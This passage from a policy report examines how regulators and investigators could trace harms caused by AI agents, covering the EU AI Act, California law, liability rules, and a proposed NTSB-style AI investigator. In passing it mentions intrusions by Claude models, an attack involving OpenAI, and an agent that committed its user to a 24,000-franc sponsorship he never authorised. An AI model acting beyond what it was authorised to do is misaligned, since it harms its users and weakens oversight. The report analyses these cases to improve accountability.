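| 21 | Providers give authorities access to the logs on a reasoned request | Covers only logs under their control |
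| 73 | Providers report serious incidents and investigate them | Providers may not alter the system in ways that could hide the cause before they inform the authorities |

Keeping logs for six months is not long enough for a slow outbreak like the spice case, in which investigators might ask for them 20 months after the order. Mahale points out that providers must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years, which is 20 times as long as the logs of what the system did.

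Article 73 has a different weakness in that it relies on the provider knowing about the incident. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm to health that an AI system causes indirectly, so an order for contaminated spice could in principle qualify. A provider must report as soon as it finds a reasonable likelihood that its system was involved, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. But when harm is diffuse, the provider may not know that anyone is ill. The ban on altering the system applies only while the provider is investigating a known incident, so the provider could have updated the agent several times before anyone suspected it.

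Most of these duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were late. Systems on the market by those dates will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

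Article 73 kept its original date, and Mahale treats it as in force since 2 August 2026. However, the amendment postponed Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. Until Article 6 applies, it is doubtful whether any provider has a high-risk system to report on.

### Would a purchasing agent count as high-risk?

Probably not. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is a safety component of a regulated product.

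The listed uses include recruitment, credit scoring, access to education, and safety components of critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply. Buying food ingredients isn't on the list. The Act would therefore probably require logs from an agent that interviews applicants for a café job, but not from one that chooses the café's food suppliers.

The product route covers products such as lifts and medical devices if they need an outside safety assessment, but it doesn't cover food. The 2026 amendment also clarified that a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The amendment's preamble excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as automation or service efficiency. A component also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, but a purchasing agent isn't a component of the food.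 The second firm's agent, which checks suppliers' papers, is closer to having a safety purpose but isn't part of a regulated product either.

The rules for agents that operate factory machines are unfinished. The amendment moved machinery out of the Act's main regime and directed the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Classifying systems by intended purpose makes sense when the danger is foreseeable, but it works badly for diffuse harms, which can start with business decisions that nobody thought of as safety decisions.

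### Traceability without a definition

Even a high-risk agent's logs might not show why it made a decision. In September 2026 Mahale examined the Act's provisions on documentation and record-keeping and found the word "traceability" only once, in Article 12, with no definition. The words "agent" and "agentic" don't appear in those provisions.

Article 12 requires enough logging to identify risks, monitor the system after its release and let deployers watch how it operates. According to Mahale, none of these purposes requires a record of which component caused a particular output. The provider must separately describe how the software's components feed into one another, but only in general terms. For the spice order, that description might show that the agent could search a directory and consult its memory, but not which of the two led it to the cheap supplier.

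Technical standards would normally supply the missing detail, and companies that follow an officially recognised one are presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. But the Commission's request for a logging standard has only 32 words on what the standard should contain, and those words refer the drafters back to Article 12. The resulting draft, prEN 18229-1, was open for comment until 20 August 2026. Drafts at that stage aren't public, so Mahale couldn't check whether this one supplies the detail. Mahale also found no recognised standard under the Act that companies could already follow.

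The Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses a high-risk system's output to make certain decisions about them, such as refusing credit. Mahale notes that this right took effect about 16 months before the logging duties that could support an explanation. The right wouldn't help the spice patients, because the purchasing agent made no decisions about individual patients.

### California's laws and the bills in Congress

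Two California laws took effect in January 2026. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) explains that one of them, AB 316, stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability just by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The food maker therefore couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent had chosen the supplier. It could still argue that the old supplier's spice would have made people ill too, because the law allows defences about causation.

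SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include injuries caused by loss of control over a model. The spice agent stayed within its instructions, so its order probably wouldn't count. Even if it did, the duty to report would fall on the model's developer, which is unlikely to know about the outbreak.

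AB 316 rules out one defence but doesn't divide responsibility between the operator and the developer. Yao proposes that courts use the interaction log to find where an agent departed from what its user had authorised. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and while he slept it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The log could show that he had authorised the search for a slot but not the payment. A log would be less decisive in the spice case, because switching suppliers was a reasonable way to carry out the instruction to cut costs.

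Congress has considered broader measures. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes a July bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm and require companies to report incidents to the government. IAPP, a privacy association, reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack in September, ahead of a planned Senate investigation. DiMolfetta's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board amid series* (2026) describes a November bill that would create a review board for cyber and AI incidents and add safeguards for federal agencies' own AI agents.

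Neither bill had become law by early December. Both will expire when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes them first.

### What victims would have to prove

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made causation easier to prove. If a victim showed that a company was at fault and that the fault had probably influenced an AI system's output, a court could have presumed that the fault caused the output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

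Suppose the food maker had carelessly failed to supervise its purchasing agent. Under the proposal, a patient might not have had to prove that better supervision would have changed the agent's choice. The patient would still have had to prove that the choice led to the illness, so the proposal wouldn't have helped much with the hardest thing to prove in a case of diffuse harm.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for injuries from defective products even if they weren't careless. If a victim presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, the court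 must presume each one the victim shows is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

The spice patients' simplest claim would be that the curry itself was defective. They wouldn't need to know that an agent had bought the spice. That is good for the patients, but it means a lawsuit might succeed without anyone having to open the agent's transcript.

The agent would matter more if it had postponed repairs and people were hurt by equipment that was sound when sold but had since worn. To use the directive against the agent's provider, victims would have to show that the agent itself was defective. Obeying an instruction to save money isn't an obvious defect, so the case might depend on whether the agent ignored a safety warning, which its transcript could show.

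### Who has the power to ask?

An inquiry into the spice outbreak would need medical records, supply records and agents' logs. Different bodies can obtain each of these:

| Body | What it can obtain | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| US health departments and CDC | Case reports, interviews and bacterial samples | Little reason to ask how a company chose its supplier |
| FDA | Supply records for food it reasonably believes is dangerous | The law excludes pricing and financial data |
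| Police | Whatever a search warrant covers | They need grounds to suspect a crime |
| Patients' lawyers | Relevant documents from companies they sue | Companies may delete logs before anyone sues |
| Model developer or host | Its own records of calls to the model | It can't compel the operator or see patients' records |
| EU AI Office | Company data and explanations from staff | It supervises only some AI systems |

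FDA is the body most likely to be able to investigate the food maker. It can demand delivery records to find out whether food is contaminated, but a transcript that compares suppliers' prices would provide little evidence about contamination. The food maker could also argue that the exclusion for pricing data covers the transcript.

The European Commission's AI Office has stronger powers over AI companies. Under the 2026 amendment, its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to keep data. But it generally supervises an agent only if the same company or corporate group made both the agent and its model. National authorities supervise most others. The amendment also allows information collected under these powers to be used only under the AI Act, so health officials might struggle to get evidence that the AI Office already held.

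Existing agencies could cooperate without a new institution. FDA could lead the inquiry, ask the food maker to preserve its transcripts as soon as a traceback reached the company, and bring in outside experts to examine them. This would work only if FDA decided that investigating the reason for a purchase was part of its job, and if the companies agreed to hand over records that FDA couldn't demand.

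### METR and the NTSB

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is examining the four intrusions by Claude models. It is doing so under a voluntary agreement with the developer, whereas the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, gets its powers from federal law.

| | NTSB | METR's inquiry at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Federal law | An agreement with Anthropic |
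| Access | Subpoenas, and a legal duty on aircraft operators to preserve wreckage and records | Transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and staff, who may share confidential information |
| Time | No fixed limit; often one to two years | Eight weeks at first, extendable if both sides agree |
| Reach beyond one company | Can compel evidence from others | Depends on others' consent |

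Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. That would be much more access than outsiders had at OpenAI, where Wijk and colleagues spent six days in total on site investigating the Hugging Face attack. METR also has expertise in AI models that a new public agency would need years to build.

But a company that grants access can limit what the public learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is separate from its inquiry into the intrusions, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that evidence had been redacted. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers can't check it without seeing the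 redacted evidence.

Outside access is becoming more common. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It has also signed a White House accord in which companies pledge to work with external auditors or evaluators. In the spice case, however, any of the three firms or their models' hosts could stop the inquiry by refusing access.

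### Should there be a dedicated AI investigator?

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal body modelled on the NTSB that could compel documents and testimony and work with experts such as METR, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. They say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face attack did so with OpenAI's consent. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the results, according to The Decoder.

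A permanent body could also compare cases. If similar failures occurred at five companies, each company would know only about its own, while an investigator with access to all five might trace them to the same model. The body could learn from accidents without having to decide who should pay. The NTSB doesn't assign legal blame, and US law keeps its conclusions about an accident's cause out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to withhold information.

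There are reasonable arguments against such a body. It could duplicate the work of agencies that understand food, medicine or machinery much better than an AI specialist would. It would hold trade secrets and dangerous technical information, and have to compete with AI companies for staff. Companies might also keep fewer records if they expected an investigator to demand them, unless the law also required them to keep specific records.

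Arnold and Llerena propose limits that would answer some of these objections: clear triggers for an investigation, a scope confined to the incident, legal protection for some confidential information, and priority for one agency, to avoid duplicate inquiries. The body would also need a secure legal basis. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government created in 2022 to study major hacking incidents, had no subpoena power. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating the Chinese hacking of US phone companies.

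The case for a dedicated investigator seems stronger than the case against, at least for incidents that involve more than one company, because voluntary agreements can't compel a firm that refuses to cooperate. But the NTSB starts with a visible crash. An AI investigator that could act only after a known AI failure would never open the spice case, so its triggers should include referrals from other agencies, for example when FDA traces an outbreak to a purchase that an agent made. FDA would then have to start asking who or what chose the supplier.
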